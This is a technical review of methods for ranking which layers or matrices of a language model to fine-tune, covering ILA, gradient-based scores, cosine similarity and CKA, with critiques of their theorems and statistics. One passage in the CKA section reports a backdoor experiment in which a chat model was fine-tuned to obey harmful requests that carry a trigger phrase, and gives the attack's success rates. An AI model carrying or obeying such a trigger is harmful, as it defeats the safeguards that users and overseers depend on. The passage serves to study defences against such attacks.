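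where $H$ limits how many updates may stay. For Llama 2-7B there are 225 matrices to consider, the 224 in the blocks and the output matrix, and more than $10^{53}$ ways to pick 56 of them to freeze. Gradient descent cannot search these choices directly. As *Adding New Tasks to a Single Network with Weight Transformations* (2018) explains, a threshold that turns a real number into 0 or 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives no direction. The remedy in that work was to run the network with the hard mask and use the slope of a smooth function only when computing gradients.

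ILA uses the smooth function throughout. It replaces each $\gamma_i$ with a sigmoid of a score $s_i$, which gives a number between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_i=\theta_{0,i}+\sigma(s_i)\,\frac{\alpha}{r}B_iA_i,\qquad\sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A score of 4 keeps 98% of a matrix's update, and a score of 0 keeps half. Gradient descent then adjusts only the 225 scores to lower the training loss, while the pretrained weights and the LoRA weights stay fixed. Sorting the scores ranks the matrices. The user then freezes the lowest-scoring quarter and trains the rest, starting from the pretrained weights.

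### An example with two matrices

Suppose a model has only an up matrix and a query matrix, each a single number, $u$ and $q$. Both start at zero. The output is $f=3u+q$, the target is 1, and the error is $1-f$ until the output reaches the target.

The error falls three times as fast when $u$ grows as when $q$ does, so gradient descent moves $u$ three times as far. Training ends with $u=0.3$ and $q=0.1$. The up matrix has removed 0.9 of the error and the query matrix 0.1.

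The mask stage then minimises

$$L(s)=1-0.9\,\sigma(s_u)-0.1\,\sigma(s_q)$$

and the slope for each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=-c_i\,\sigma(s_i)\big(1-\sigma(s_i)\big),\qquad c_u=0.9,\;c_q=0.1$$

If both scores start at 2, each matrix keeps 88% of its update. One gradient step of size 1 raises the up matrix's score by 0.094 and the query matrix's by 0.010. The up matrix ranks higher, so someone freezing only one of the two would freeze the query matrix. In the second training run, $u$ rises to one third and the error again reaches zero.

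### What the stability theorem proves

Someone using ILA has to decide when to stop the first training. Shi and colleagues offer a theorem intended to show that the exact stopping point matters little once the loss is stable.

The theorem compares the updates after two consecutive training steps, $t$ and $t+1$. For each of them, it starts from the same mask and takes a single gradient step of size $\eta$, which gives the masks $\gamma'_t$ and $\gamma'_{t+1}$. It assumes that the loss changes by at most $L_1$, and its gradient by at most $L_2$, per unit of movement in the weights. It also assumes that the size of the weight vector stays below $Q$, and that one training step moves the weights by at most $R\varepsilon$. Then

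$$\|\gamma'_t-\gamma'_{t+1}\|\le\eta\,(QL_2+L_1)\,R\varepsilon$$

The proof is short. The slope for each entry of the mask is the update multiplied by the gradient of the loss. Between the two training steps that product can change because the gradient changed, which gives the term $QL_2$, or because the update changed, which gives $L_1$. Both effects are proportional to how far the weights moved. (The written proof has the full weights where the update belongs, a slip that affects the constant but not the argument.)

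The theorem bounds the difference between masks after only one gradient step, but the mask stage runs through 128 batches. It also compares neighbouring training steps. For points a thousand steps apart, the same reasoning allows a difference a thousand times as large, which is little help to someone who wants to stop after a quarter of the run. Even a small difference between masks can change the ranking, since two matrices with nearly equal scores can swap places.

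The theorem also assumes much of its conclusion. Weights can drift in directions that leave the loss unchanged, so a stable loss does not imply stable weights, and the theorem has to assume separately that they barely move. Even a perfect stability result would show only that the method picks the same matrices each time, and those could be the wrong ones.

### What the ranking costs

Shi and colleagues measured 6,671 milliseconds per step for the first training and 5,343 for the mask stage on Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B. The mask stage learns only 225 numbers, but it still runs every batch forwards through the network and sends gradients back, so each step takes 80% as long as an ordinary one. Its 128 batches take 11 minutes, roughly the time of 100 ordinary training steps.

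Most of the compute therefore goes into the first training run. Shi and colleagues say that 25 to 50% of a normal run is enough, because rankings taken at those points closely match the final one. They tested this with Llama 2-7B on LIMA, where their LoRA setting was 20 passes over 1,000 examples, so a quarter of the run is five passes. A quarter of their three-pass run on No Robots would be less than one pass, though over more examples, so the rule may not carry over to other datasets.

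The time saved in later runs is small by comparison. Training only the top 30% of matrices shortened a LoRA step from 403 to 359 milliseconds, or 11%. At that rate, if the ranking takes a quarter as long as a run, it takes three later runs to recover that time. The saving was larger with full fine-tuning, where the step time fell from 396 to 304 milliseconds.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

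If ILA's rankings held across datasets, one ranking per model would be enough. Shi and colleagues test this by taking the top 75% of matrices from rankings learned on different datasets and computing their pairwise Jaccard overlap, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. They report values of 0.89 to 0.93, which they describe as nearly 90% overlap.

That figure needs a baseline, because two sets that each contain three quarters of the matrices must overlap heavily. If the sets are random, a matrix belongs to both with probability $0.75^2=0.5625$ and to at least one with probability $1-0.25^2=0.9375$. The expected overlap is about

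$$\frac{0.5625}{0.9375}=0.60$$

Even two rankings that disagreed as much as possible about which quarter to freeze would score 0.50.

The frozen quarters are a better thing to compare, since they are what the method selects for removal from training. If $J$ is the overlap between the top three quarters, the overlap between the frozen quarters follows from it:

$$J_{frozen}=\frac{2J-1}{2-J}$$

An overlap of 0.90 becomes 0.73, and the chance level of 0.60 becomes 0.14. The table applies this conversion to the comparisons that Shi and colleagues report. The last column gives the result as a number of matrices, based on a quarter of 225 being about 56.

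| Rankings compared | Overlap of top 75% | Overlap of frozen quarters | Frozen matrices in common, of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random rankings | 0.60 | 0.14 | 14 |
| Different datasets, same model | 0.89–0.93 | 0.70–0.80 | 46–50 |
| Different random seeds | 0.91–0.92 | 0.75–0.78 | 48–49 |
| 25% of training and later points | 0.90–0.91 | 0.73–0.75 | 47–48 |
| 1% of training and later points | 0.69–0.70 | 0.29–0.31 | 25–26 |
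| Different starting scores | 0.78–0.88 | 0.46–0.68 | 35–45 |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning | 0.76–0.86 | 0.42–0.63 | 33–43 |
| Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B | 0.66–0.75 | 0.24–0.40 | 21–32 |

The rankings from different datasets still agree after correcting for chance. They would have 14 matrices in common by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3, and they have at least 46. On Llama 2-7B, changing the dataset altered the ranking hardly more than changing the seed did (agreement was 0.90 to 0.91 across datasets and 0.91 to 0.92 across seeds). The seeds may have varied only the mask stage and not the first training, in which case the seed figures understate the noise.

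Agreement is much weaker after 1% of training, when the model has been trained on the equivalent of 200 LIMA examples. Fewer than half the matrices in the frozen quarter at that point are also in the final one.

Shi and colleagues somewhat overstate the method's robustness to its starting scores. Starting at 4 instead of 1 changed which matrices fell in the frozen quarter more than switching the training data from 1,000 hand-picked answers to 52,000 written by GPT-4 did. The starting score is an arbitrary setting, so anyone reusing a published ranking needs to know what it was.

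Shi and colleagues compared rankings learned with LoRA and with full fine-tuning to see how well they transfer between the two methods. When both methods used the same dataset, the overlap was 0.84 on LIMA, 0.80 on No Robots and 0.86 on Alpaca-GPT4. The main experiments used rankings from No Robots, where an overlap of 0.80 means that about 37 of the 56 frozen matrices were the same. They describe LoRA as a strong approximation to full fine-tuning for this purpose. The overlap is clearly better than chance, but applying a LoRA ranking to full fine-tuning will freeze about 19 matrices that a full fine-tuning ranking would have left trainable.

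The overlap between Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B averages about 0.70, only modestly above the 0.60 expected by chance. Shi and colleagues still tried Llama's No Robots ranking on Mistral, where about 27 of the 56 frozen matrices were ones that Mistral's own ranking would also freeze. The MMLU score was nearly the same as with Mistral's own ranking (62.10 against 62.14), but MT-Bench fell from 4.87 to 4.72, close to the 4.68 of ordinary LoRA.

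All these overlaps are for the top 75%. Shi and colleagues also recommend training only the top 10 to 30%, but they do not report how stable the ranking is in that range.

### Why the datasets agree

Shi and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that alignment teaches a model similar skills whatever the dataset, in line with the style hypothesis. But their three datasets are all general collections of instructions and answers, so the test covers few of the tasks that people fine-tune models for. A further experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found an overlap of 0.86, but it also compared similar datasets, both made up of worked mathematical solutions. Ranking the same model's weight matrices once on conversation and once on mathematics would separate the explanations. If those rankings also agreed at 0.90, the agreement would reflect the model or the training method more than anything about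 alignment.

Agreement is lower in studies with more varied tasks. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* ranks whole blocks instead of matrices, and its tasks include programming, Chinese instructions and general English instructions. The top 7 of 24 blocks overlapped by 39.5% on average, compared with about 17% expected by chance, so the low figure is partly due to the smaller sets. On average, two tasks shared about four of their seven blocks, where chance would give two. Only the first three blocks were in the top seven for all four tasks. Even after allowing for chance, the selections varied more than ILA's.

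*Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version of the learned mask to select individual weights rather than whole matrices. In models trained on several tasks at once, the tiny sets of weights selected for different tasks barely overlapped. Two tasks can therefore need the same matrix but use different weights within it.

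### What the scores leave out

The definition that Shi and colleagues start from limits the number of updates that may stay. The problem that they actually solve has no such limit:

$$\min_s\;L\big(\theta_0+\sigma(s)\odot\Delta\big)$$

Without the limit, the mask stage favors keeping any update that helps at all. In the two-matrix example, both scores rise throughout the mask stage. After 1,000 steps of size 1, they are about 6.8 and 4.6, and the matrices keep 99.9% and 99.0% of their updates. The order is still right, but only because the up matrix's score rose faster, so the ranking only reflects how far each score had moved when the mask stage stopped.

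The limit would matter most when two matrices have learned the same correction and either update would be enough. The best mask under the limit keeps one update and uses the other place for something else. ILA may give both matrices similar scores, and then freeze both or neither.

Panigrahi and colleagues kept their mask small by building it on a starting set, $\gamma_{base}$, of the few weights that had moved furthest in training:

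$$\gamma=\gamma_{base}\odot(1-\sigma(S))+(1-\gamma_{base})\odot\sigma(S)$$

They started with $\sigma(S)$ near zero, so the mask began almost equal to $\gamma_{base}$, and took only 100 gradient steps, which allowed few additions or removals. They note that penalizing the size of $\sigma(S)$ could also limit these changes.

The missing limit may also help explain why the starting score matters. When training has fully converged, making any single update slightly larger or smaller barely changes the loss, since otherwise training would already have made that adjustment. The slopes that move ILA's scores then arise mainly because the starting scores shrink all the updates at once. A starting score of 4 shrinks them by 2% and a starting score of 1 by 27%, so the two settings test the model under quite different conditions, and there is no obvious reason for their rankings to agree exactly. Real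 runs stop before full convergence, so this can only be part of the explanation.

Another weakness is that ILA fits its scores to the training loss, so an update can score highly by helping the model memorise particular answers rather than by improving its answers in general. The risk is greatest in long runs such as the 20 passes over LIMA. Fitting the scores on examples held back from the first training run would avoid much of this problem and take almost no extra computation.

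Shi and colleagues describe the frozen matrices as those whose changes would harm the model, but the scores do not establish this. A low score usually means that an update did little to reduce the training loss, which can happen without the update doing harm. A score that fell below its starting value would be a clearer sign of harm, because the loss then improved as the update shrank. Shi and colleagues do not report how many scores, if any, fell below their starting values.

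### Undoing an update and freezing a matrix

The larger difference is between undoing part of a finished update and freezing those weights from the start. Matrices trained together adapt to each other's changes, so if one is frozen, the others can learn to compensate.

In the two-matrix example, undoing the up matrix's change after training brings back 90% of the error. But if the up matrix is frozen from the beginning, the query matrix grows to 1 on its own and the error still reaches zero, though this takes ten times as many steps as joint training. The scores are therefore informative about the speed of learning but not about the final result, which is the same whichever matrix one freezes.

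The nine-to-one ratio also depends on the optimiser. AdamW, which Shi and colleagues used, rescales its steps so that weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. If they moved equally, $u$ and $q$ would both end near 0.25, and the ratio of their contributions would be three to one.

Panigrahi and colleagues provide evidence on both sides of this question. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on classification tasks, then copied the fine-tuned values of selected weights into the pretrained model, which they call grafting. Copying 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Starting again from the pretrained model and training only the selected weights usually worked better than grafting. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, full fine-tuning scored 88.0%, grafting 84.7% and retraining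 the selected weights 87.4%. The weights that mattered in the joint update were therefore also enough when trained alone, which ILA needs to be true of the matrices it keeps.

Grafting only the bias terms gave poor results, so they contributed little to the joint update. Yet training only the biases from the start, as BitFit does, scored 87.8% on QNLI. A set of weights with a low score can therefore still be able to learn the whole task. This weakens the claim that high-ranked matrices are essential more than it weakens the case for freezing low-ranked ones, because a matrix that could learn the task may still be safe to freeze if others can learn it instead.

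Panigrahi and colleagues obtained these results with plain gradient descent. After training with AdamW, they could not find small regions that worked well unless they added a penalty on how far the weights moved. ILA may not have the same problem, because keeping three quarters of all matrices is far less demanding than keeping one weight in 10,000. Still, the result suggests that AdamW spreads the learning across more weights, which would make the matrices differ less and so be harder to rank.

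Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* that stability across datasets does not show that the scores measure the right thing. They cite ILA's high overlaps as evidence of stability within one way of measuring importance, and show that another way can select different layers. They ranked blocks by how much the loss rises when each block is skipped in the pretrained model, and again by how large an update each block receives in fine-tuning. The two rankings were negatively correlated in every ordinary transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, with early blocks mattering most by the first measure and late blocks by the second. For Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was close to zero.

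A direct test of ILA would freeze each matrix in turn and train the rest, but that takes 225 runs. A test that takes much less compute is to freeze the highest-ranked quarter of the matrices in a single run. If the scores predict the effect of freezing, that run should do clearly worse than the runs with random quarters frozen. Shi and colleagues did not include such a run in their controls.

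## Ranking layers from gradients, activations and weight changes

Learning the mask requires a training run before the actual fine-tuning run. Other methods rank layers using a few gradients, the activations passed between blocks, or how much removing a block harms the model, and some take only seconds. Most rank whole blocks instead of single matrices. The methods measure different properties, and in many transformers some of their rankings are nearly opposite.

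### Gradients

The gradient norm of layer $l$ is the rate at which the loss on the new data falls when the layer's weights move in the best direction:

$$G_l=\|\nabla_{\theta_l}L\|$$

Computing the gradients of each layer takes examples with answers and a backward pass, but no training. Liu and Litman (2025), in *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction*, used these gradients to choose which blocks to train in models that classify why a writer changed a sentence. They argue that a layer with a large gradient contributes more to reducing the loss and carries more information about the task.

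One method sorts the blocks by gradient norm and splits the list where the sum of the two groups' variances is smallest. With norms of 10, 9, 3, 2 and 1, splitting after the 9 gives a sum of 0.9 and any other split gives at least 9.7, so the two blocks with the largest norms get LoRA updates. By default, the method repeats this at every training step. A block skipped at one step may be updated at the next, so this is not freezing in the strict sense.

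A large gradient may only reflect a large input. If a matrix computes $y=Wx$, its gradient for one token has the size

$$\|\nabla_W L\|=\Big\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\Big\|\,\|x\|$$

so doubling the input doubles the gradient even when the error signal at $y$ stays the same. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, correct for this by dividing by the typical size of the input $\phi_l$ that the trained addition receives. They call the result the resnorm:

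$$R_l=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_{\theta_l}L\|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_l\|^2}}$$

They derive it from a simplified case with squared error and a linear addition, where the squared size of the correction a layer can make is $g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g$. Here $g$ is the gradient and $\Sigma$ describes how the layer's inputs vary in each direction. The practical formula replaces $\Sigma$ with a single number, so it leaves out differences between directions that affect training. If one input feature has a hundredth of the variance of another, gradient descent with a single step size learns its weight a hundred times more slowly. Xu and colleagues found that early layers often had a larger resnorm than later ones but were harder to train for this reason.

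The empirical Fisher score squares the gradient for each weight and each example before averaging. Let $g_{ij}$ be the slope of the log-probability of answer $i$ with respect to the layer's weight $j$. For a layer with $d_l$ weights and $N$ examples, the score is

$$I_l=\frac{1}{N d_l}\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}^2$$

The Fisher score averages squared gradients, so opposite gradients don't cancel. If one example has a gradient of 1 for some weight and another has −1, the average gradient is 0 but the Fisher score is 1. The score measures how sensitive the answers' probabilities are to a weight, not how much training that weight would help. In this example, moving the weight in either direction improves one answer and worsens the other.

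A high score can be a reason to train or to freeze, depending on the data used to compute it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for reducing forgetting, computes Fisher scores on earlier tasks and penalises changes to high-scoring weights. If the same formula is applied to the new data, a high score can be a reason to train a weight.

### The size of the weight change

The size of a layer's update,

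$$P_l=\|\Delta W_l\|_F$$

is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is easy to compute but needs a finished fine-tuning run. A large update can also have little effect, for example when it changes only weights that multiply inputs close to zero.

Gradients and weight changes can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose that each layer has a single weight, and that moving it by $w$ changes the loss by $-gw+\tfrac12hw^2$, where $g$ is the initial gradient and $h$ is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. Training stops at $w=g/h$, having reduced the loss by $g^2/(2h)$. If layer A has $g=4$ and $h=8$, and layer B has $g=1$ and $h=0.5$, then A moves by 0.5 and B by 2. Layer A ranks first by gradient and layer B by weight change, although each reduces the loss by 1. In the simplified case that Xu and colleagues analyse, $h$ is the average squared input, so the resnorm is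 $g/\sqrt{h}$, or 1.41 for both layers.

Abbes and colleagues found a similar opposition in real transformers. Across layers, the size of the LoRA update had an average rank correlation of −0.66 with the gradient norm and −0.89 with the resnorm. They repeated the measurement with full fine-tuning on 13 models to check that LoRA was not the cause. The layers that changed most under LoRA also tended to change most under full fine-tuning.

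### Removing a block

Because every block adds its output to the residual stream, one can delete a block and let the stream pass through unchanged. The rise in loss is a measure of how much the model relies on that block:

$$N_l=L(\text{model without block }l)-L(\text{model})$$

Testing blocks by removing them one at a time takes one evaluation per block and no gradients, but it can miss redundancy. Suppose two blocks do the same work and the model needs only one of them. Both appear useless because removing either one alone does no harm, even though removing both ruins the model.

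Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, address this by averaging a layer's contribution over all the sets $S$ of other layers that might be present:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ layers and $v(S)$ is the model's performance with only the layers in $S$. In the example, each layer adds 1 when the other is absent and 0 when the other is present, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

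The exact calculation needs a separate test for every possible set of layers, which is impossible for a large model. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) scored the attention and feed-forward parts of each block separately. They made the calculation practical by removing at most four parts at a time and sampling only neighbouring ones, but the resulting estimate cannot detect when two distant layers do the same work.

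In Llama 3-8B, the three highest-scoring parts out of 64 accounted for 29.1% of the total value, compared with 4.7% under an equal division. These three were the attention and feed-forward parts of the first block and the feed-forward part of the second. Removing any one of them reduced the model to roughly random guessing, while removing any other single part usually did little harm. The most important parts of Llama 3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B were also near the input.

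Deleting a block is a far larger change than fine-tuning it. A model may depend completely on its first block and still tolerate a small adjustment to that block's weights, so removing a block only indirectly measures its importance for old abilities.

### When layers overlap

Redundancy also affects rankings made for training, because the layers with the highest individual scores may not be the best combination. Suppose that changing two layers by $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ changes the loss by

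$$-\theta_1-\theta_2+\tfrac12\theta_1^2+\tfrac12\theta_2^2+c\,\theta_1\theta_2$$

where $c$ measures how far their corrections overlap. Training either layer alone reduces the loss by 0.5, and training both reduces it by $1/(1+c)$. With no overlap that is 1, but with $c=0.9$ it is only 0.53, so the second layer adds almost nothing.

Xu and colleagues call this overlap coupling. They show that weak coupling between layers guarantees a larger total correction, and recommend spreading the trained layers evenly through the network when training only some of them. They combine each layer's resnorm, training cost and measured performance into a reusable summary called a Layer Card. With Qwen3-8B, they trained LoRA additions in 5 of 35 layers. Training was 55 to 75% faster than with additions in every layer, and performance was 9 to 17% lower. They describe this performance as close to full-layer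 LoRA, but if the drop is relative, a model that would have scored 60 would instead score about 50 to 55.

### Cosine similarity between input and output

A block's input and output can be compared without any answers or gradients. For each prompt, one takes the vector that enters the block and the vector that leaves it and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s=\frac{h_{in}\cdot h_{out}}{\|h_{in}\|\,\|h_{out}\|}$$

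Take an input of $(3,4)$, which has length 5. A block that adds $(3,-4)$ produces $(6,0)$, and the cosine is

$$\frac{3\times6+4\times0}{5\times6}=0.6$$

A block that adds $(3,4)$ produces $(6,8)$, for which the cosine is

$$\frac{3\times6+4\times8}{5\times10}=1$$

A block that only multiplies its input by a positive number scores 1, the same as a block that does nothing, because the factor cancels. But the rescaling still affects the model. In Llama-type models, later blocks normalise their inputs, so if a block doubles the stream, their additions stay the same size and each counts for half as much relative to the stream.

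Depth affects the score too, since the stream usually grows longer as it passes through the network. Adding a vector of length 5 at a right angle to the stream gives a cosine of 0.71 if the stream has length 5, and 0.995 if it has length 50. So a late block can add a vector as long as an early block does and still have a much higher similarity.

### Layer-selective LoRA

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, use this similarity to choose which blocks to train. They run 100 prompts from the new training set through the pretrained model and average each block's cosine similarity at the last prompt token. Blocks that score below 0.85 get LoRA adapters, and the rest stay frozen. Scoring took 2.8 seconds on Llama-3.2-3B. A single prompt gave nearly the same ranking as 1,000 prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.938.

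They train these blocks because low similarity goes with a high Fisher score on the new data. Across four models and two tasks, mathematics and programming, the rank correlations between similarity and Fisher score ranged from −0.76 to −0.91. Depth may account for part of these strong correlations, because Fisher scores were mostly high in the early blocks, fell with depth and rose again at the end, while similarity followed the reverse pattern. Comparing blocks at similar depths would show whether cosine similarity helps predict a block's Fisher score once its position is known.

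The reported p-values for Llama-3.2-1B are also too small. They match a calculation with 32 blocks, but this model has 16. With 16 blocks, the p-values are about 0.0001 for mathematics and 0.0006 for programming, instead of the reported 0.00000001 and 0.0000005. The correlations are still statistically significant if the blocks are assumed to be independent observations, but neighbouring blocks are not independent.

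For the main experiments, Pang and colleagues trained each model for three passes over a mathematics or programming dataset. They measured retention with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science: ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and Social IQA. For the models trained on mathematics, the table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests and on the retention tests. In the random control, they trained the same number of randomly chosen blocks.

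| Model | Test | Untuned | All blocks | Random blocks | Selected blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mathematics | 32.6 | 51.8 | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| | Retention | 33.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 55.0 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| | Retention | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mathematics | 54.3 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 64.8 |
| | Retention | 32.0 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
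| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 38.1 | 55.4 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| | Retention | 64.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

Selective training had the best average among the fine-tuned models in every row. Its gains over ordinary LoRA in mathematics are small, between 0.4 and 1.1 points. One of the three tests has only 254 questions but counts for a third of the average. If two models disagree on a quarter of the questions, the standard error of the difference in their averages is about 1.3 points. The results are therefore better evidence that the two methods perform equally in mathematics than that selective training improves on ordinary LoRA.

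The retention gains are larger, ranging from 6.0 to 14.3 points, and the random control shows how much of each gain comes from the ranking. On Llama-3.2-3B, training random blocks recovered 12.9 of the 14.3 points, more than either EWC or another standard penalty on weight changes. Most of the benefit on this model therefore came from training fewer blocks, regardless of which ones. On Mistral-7B, random selection recovered only 1.5 of the 9.2 points. The ranking outperformed random selection on all four models, but the size of its contribution is uncertain because each control is a single random selection.

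The programming results were similar, but those experiments had no random control. Selective training scored 0.1 to 1.6 points higher than ordinary LoRA on programming problems and 1.2 to 6.2 points higher on retention. In the mathematical runs, it also reduced memory use by 4.2 to 14.4% and training time by 10.0 to 29.6%.

### Why the theorem does not order the blocks

Pang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the link between similarity and Fisher scores. Under assumptions about how the block's output affects the task, it states that

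$$I_l\ge A_l(1-s_l)$$

If $A_l$ were the same for every block, lower similarity would guarantee a higher minimum Fisher score. But $A_l$ depends on the size of the block's weights, the lengths of its inputs and outputs, and how sensitive the task is to that block. Suppose one block has a similarity of 0.6 and $A_l=1$, and another has a similarity of 0.9 and $A_l=10$. Their minimum Fisher scores are 0.4 and 1.0, the reverse of the order the method assumes.

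Even with equal constants, the theorem would give only a minimum score for each block, and the actual scores could be in any order above those minimums. The argument for using similarity in place of Fisher scores therefore depends on the measured correlations.

It is also unclear why a high Fisher score on the new data should mark a block as safe to train, since the score contains no information about old abilities. Pang and colleagues trained each block of Llama-3.2-1B separately and found that both the gain in mathematics and the retention of old abilities varied by block. Correlating those 16 results with the similarity scores would test the method directly, but they do not report this correlation.

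### What the retention tests measure

Random guessing on the three retention tests would score about 27.8% on average, since two of them have four options and Social IQA has three. The untuned Llama-3-8B scored 32.0%, only slightly above guessing, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.1%. After training on programming, Llama-3-8B scored 61.7% with ordinary LoRA and 67.4% with selected blocks.

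Fine-tuning on a programming dataset probably doubled the model's score by teaching it to give answers in a form that could be scored. The untuned model had probably already learned many of the answers, since the dataset is unlikely to have taught it enough science and common sense to explain the gain. Pang and colleagues instead call the gain positive transfer.

Scores below chance support this explanation. After mathematical training with ordinary LoRA, Llama-3-8B scored 18.5% on Social IQA, where guessing would give 33.3%. The untuned Llama-3.2-1B scored 6.7% on a mathematics test with five options. A model that always named a valid option would be very unlikely to score so low. Reporting the number of unreadable answers and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options would help distinguish lost knowledge from a lost ability to answer in the expected format.

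Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B are the more informative models because both scored far above chance before training. Selection was only 1.4 points better than random on Llama-3.2-3B, a difference that chance could explain, but 7.7 points better on Mistral-7B. The Mistral-7B result is therefore the best evidence that the ranking helps, although that model's scores may also partly reflect answer format.

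### How representations change between blocks

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two blocks arrange a whole set of prompts, instead of comparing vectors one at a time. Let each row of $X_a$ and $X_b$ hold one prompt's vector at blocks $a$ and $b$, after subtracting the average over prompts. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(a,b)=\frac{\|X_b^\top X_a\|_F^2}{\|X_a^\top X_a\|_F\,\|X_b^\top X_b\|_F}$$

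A CKA of 1 means the prompts are arranged the same way relative to one another, apart from rotation and overall size. If a block rotated every vector by 90 degrees, the cosine between input and output would be 0, but CKA would be 1. CKA can therefore miss a change that affects all prompts alike, even if later blocks depend on it.

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) averaged the CKA between each block and its neighbours and looked for blocks where the average was low. The calculation needs only a set of prompts. They then fine-tuned the models, restored small groups of neighbouring blocks to their weights from before fine-tuning, and measured how much the loss on the new task rose. This rise is each group's importance for the new data, $I_{new}$.

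Across five chat models and five datasets, the rank correlation between CKA and this loss was between −0.51 and −0.97, so the blocks where the representation changed sharply before fine-tuning were also those whose updates mattered most. The ranking of blocks by loss was fairly stable across datasets, with average correlations of 0.61 to 0.87, which is why Liu and colleagues call these blocks data-oblivious.

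However, all five models had already been through chat training. For the pretrained Llama 2-7B, the only base model tested, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. This result gives little reason to choose blocks by CKA when using SFT to turn a base model into an assistant.

Liu and colleagues also trained only the five blocks with the lowest CKA in Llama 2-7B-Chat. The loss fell faster than when they trained the five blocks with the highest CKA, and nearly as fast as in full training. They followed these runs for at most 50 steps and did not include a run that trained five random blocks for comparison.

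In another experiment, the chat model was fine-tuned on data that taught it to obey harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded 35.0% of the time with no blocks frozen, 17.7% with the five highest-CKA blocks frozen and 9.0% with the five lowest-CKA blocks frozen. Freezing the lowest-CKA blocks, which the ranking marked as important, hindered learning more, as expected if the ranking is right.

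### Where the rankings agree

The measures fall into rough groups according to which part of a transformer they rank highest.

| Measure | What it needs | Blocks it tends to rank highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Prompts with answers, backward passes | Often those that do most harm when removed |
| Resnorm | The same, plus the size of each layer's inputs | Earliest |
| Fisher score | Prompts with answers, a gradient for each example | Early, and the last few |
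| Low cosine similarity | Prompts, forward passes | Early, and the last few |
| Low CKA with neighbours | Prompts, forward passes | 8 to 14 in Llama 2-7B-Chat |
| Effect of removal, Shapley values | A test set, repeated evaluations | Earliest |
| Size of weight change | A finished fine-tuning run | Late |

Abbes and colleagues compared several of these measures on the same models. In transformers, the gradient norm and resnorm had moderate average rank correlations with the effect of removal (0.47 and 0.46). Fisher scores also rose with the effect of removal and fell with the size of the weight change. The average size of a layer's activations instead correlated with the weight changes (0.84).

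Two rankings can agree without either being useful for training. Abbes and colleagues tested the usefulness of rankings by training about a sixth of the blocks, taken from either the top or the bottom of each ranking, and averaging accuracy over multiple-choice tests. When they ranked blocks by the effect of removing them, the top group scored 52.4% and the bottom group 59.3% on Qwen3-8B, but the top group did better on Llama-3.1-8B, with 55.5% against 51.7%. Of the six measures they report for both models, only resnorm had a top group that outscored the bottom group on both, by 5.2 and 1.1 points. In a wider comparison that included text generation and three random seeds, resnorm did no better than random placement.

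The size of the weight change was more informative about interference between tasks. Abbes and colleagues trained the same six blocks of a model on one task and then on another. Perplexity on the first task rose by an average factor of 3.24 when they trained the blocks that changed most in fine-tuning, and by a factor of 2.33 when they trained the blocks that changed least. Before the second task, perplexity on the first was slightly worse with the least-changed blocks (2.00 instead of 1.71), but this difference is too small to explain the gap.

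They recommend placing LoRA additions away from the early blocks that the model relies on most. Their own experiment gives some reason to doubt this advice. In these transformers, the blocks that change least tend to be those whose removal does the most harm, and training the least-changed blocks caused less forgetting. Pang and colleagues also found that training blocks with low similarity, many of which are early, caused less forgetting. One experiment measured forgetting of a recently learned task and the other measured loss of abilities from pretraining, but neither supports freezing a block just because the model needs it.

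### Whether finding a function shows where to train

Many ranking methods assume that the right place to change a function is the block that performs it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, which has 28 blocks.

To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of its subject, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring feed-forward layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. A large recovery suggested those layers carried the fact. Separately, they used an editing method called ROME to change one feed-forward matrix so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

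Edits generally did not work better where the recovery was larger, so location was a poor guide to where to edit. The correlation between recovery and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at block 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, and close to zero at most other blocks. The choice of block alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to 94.8%.

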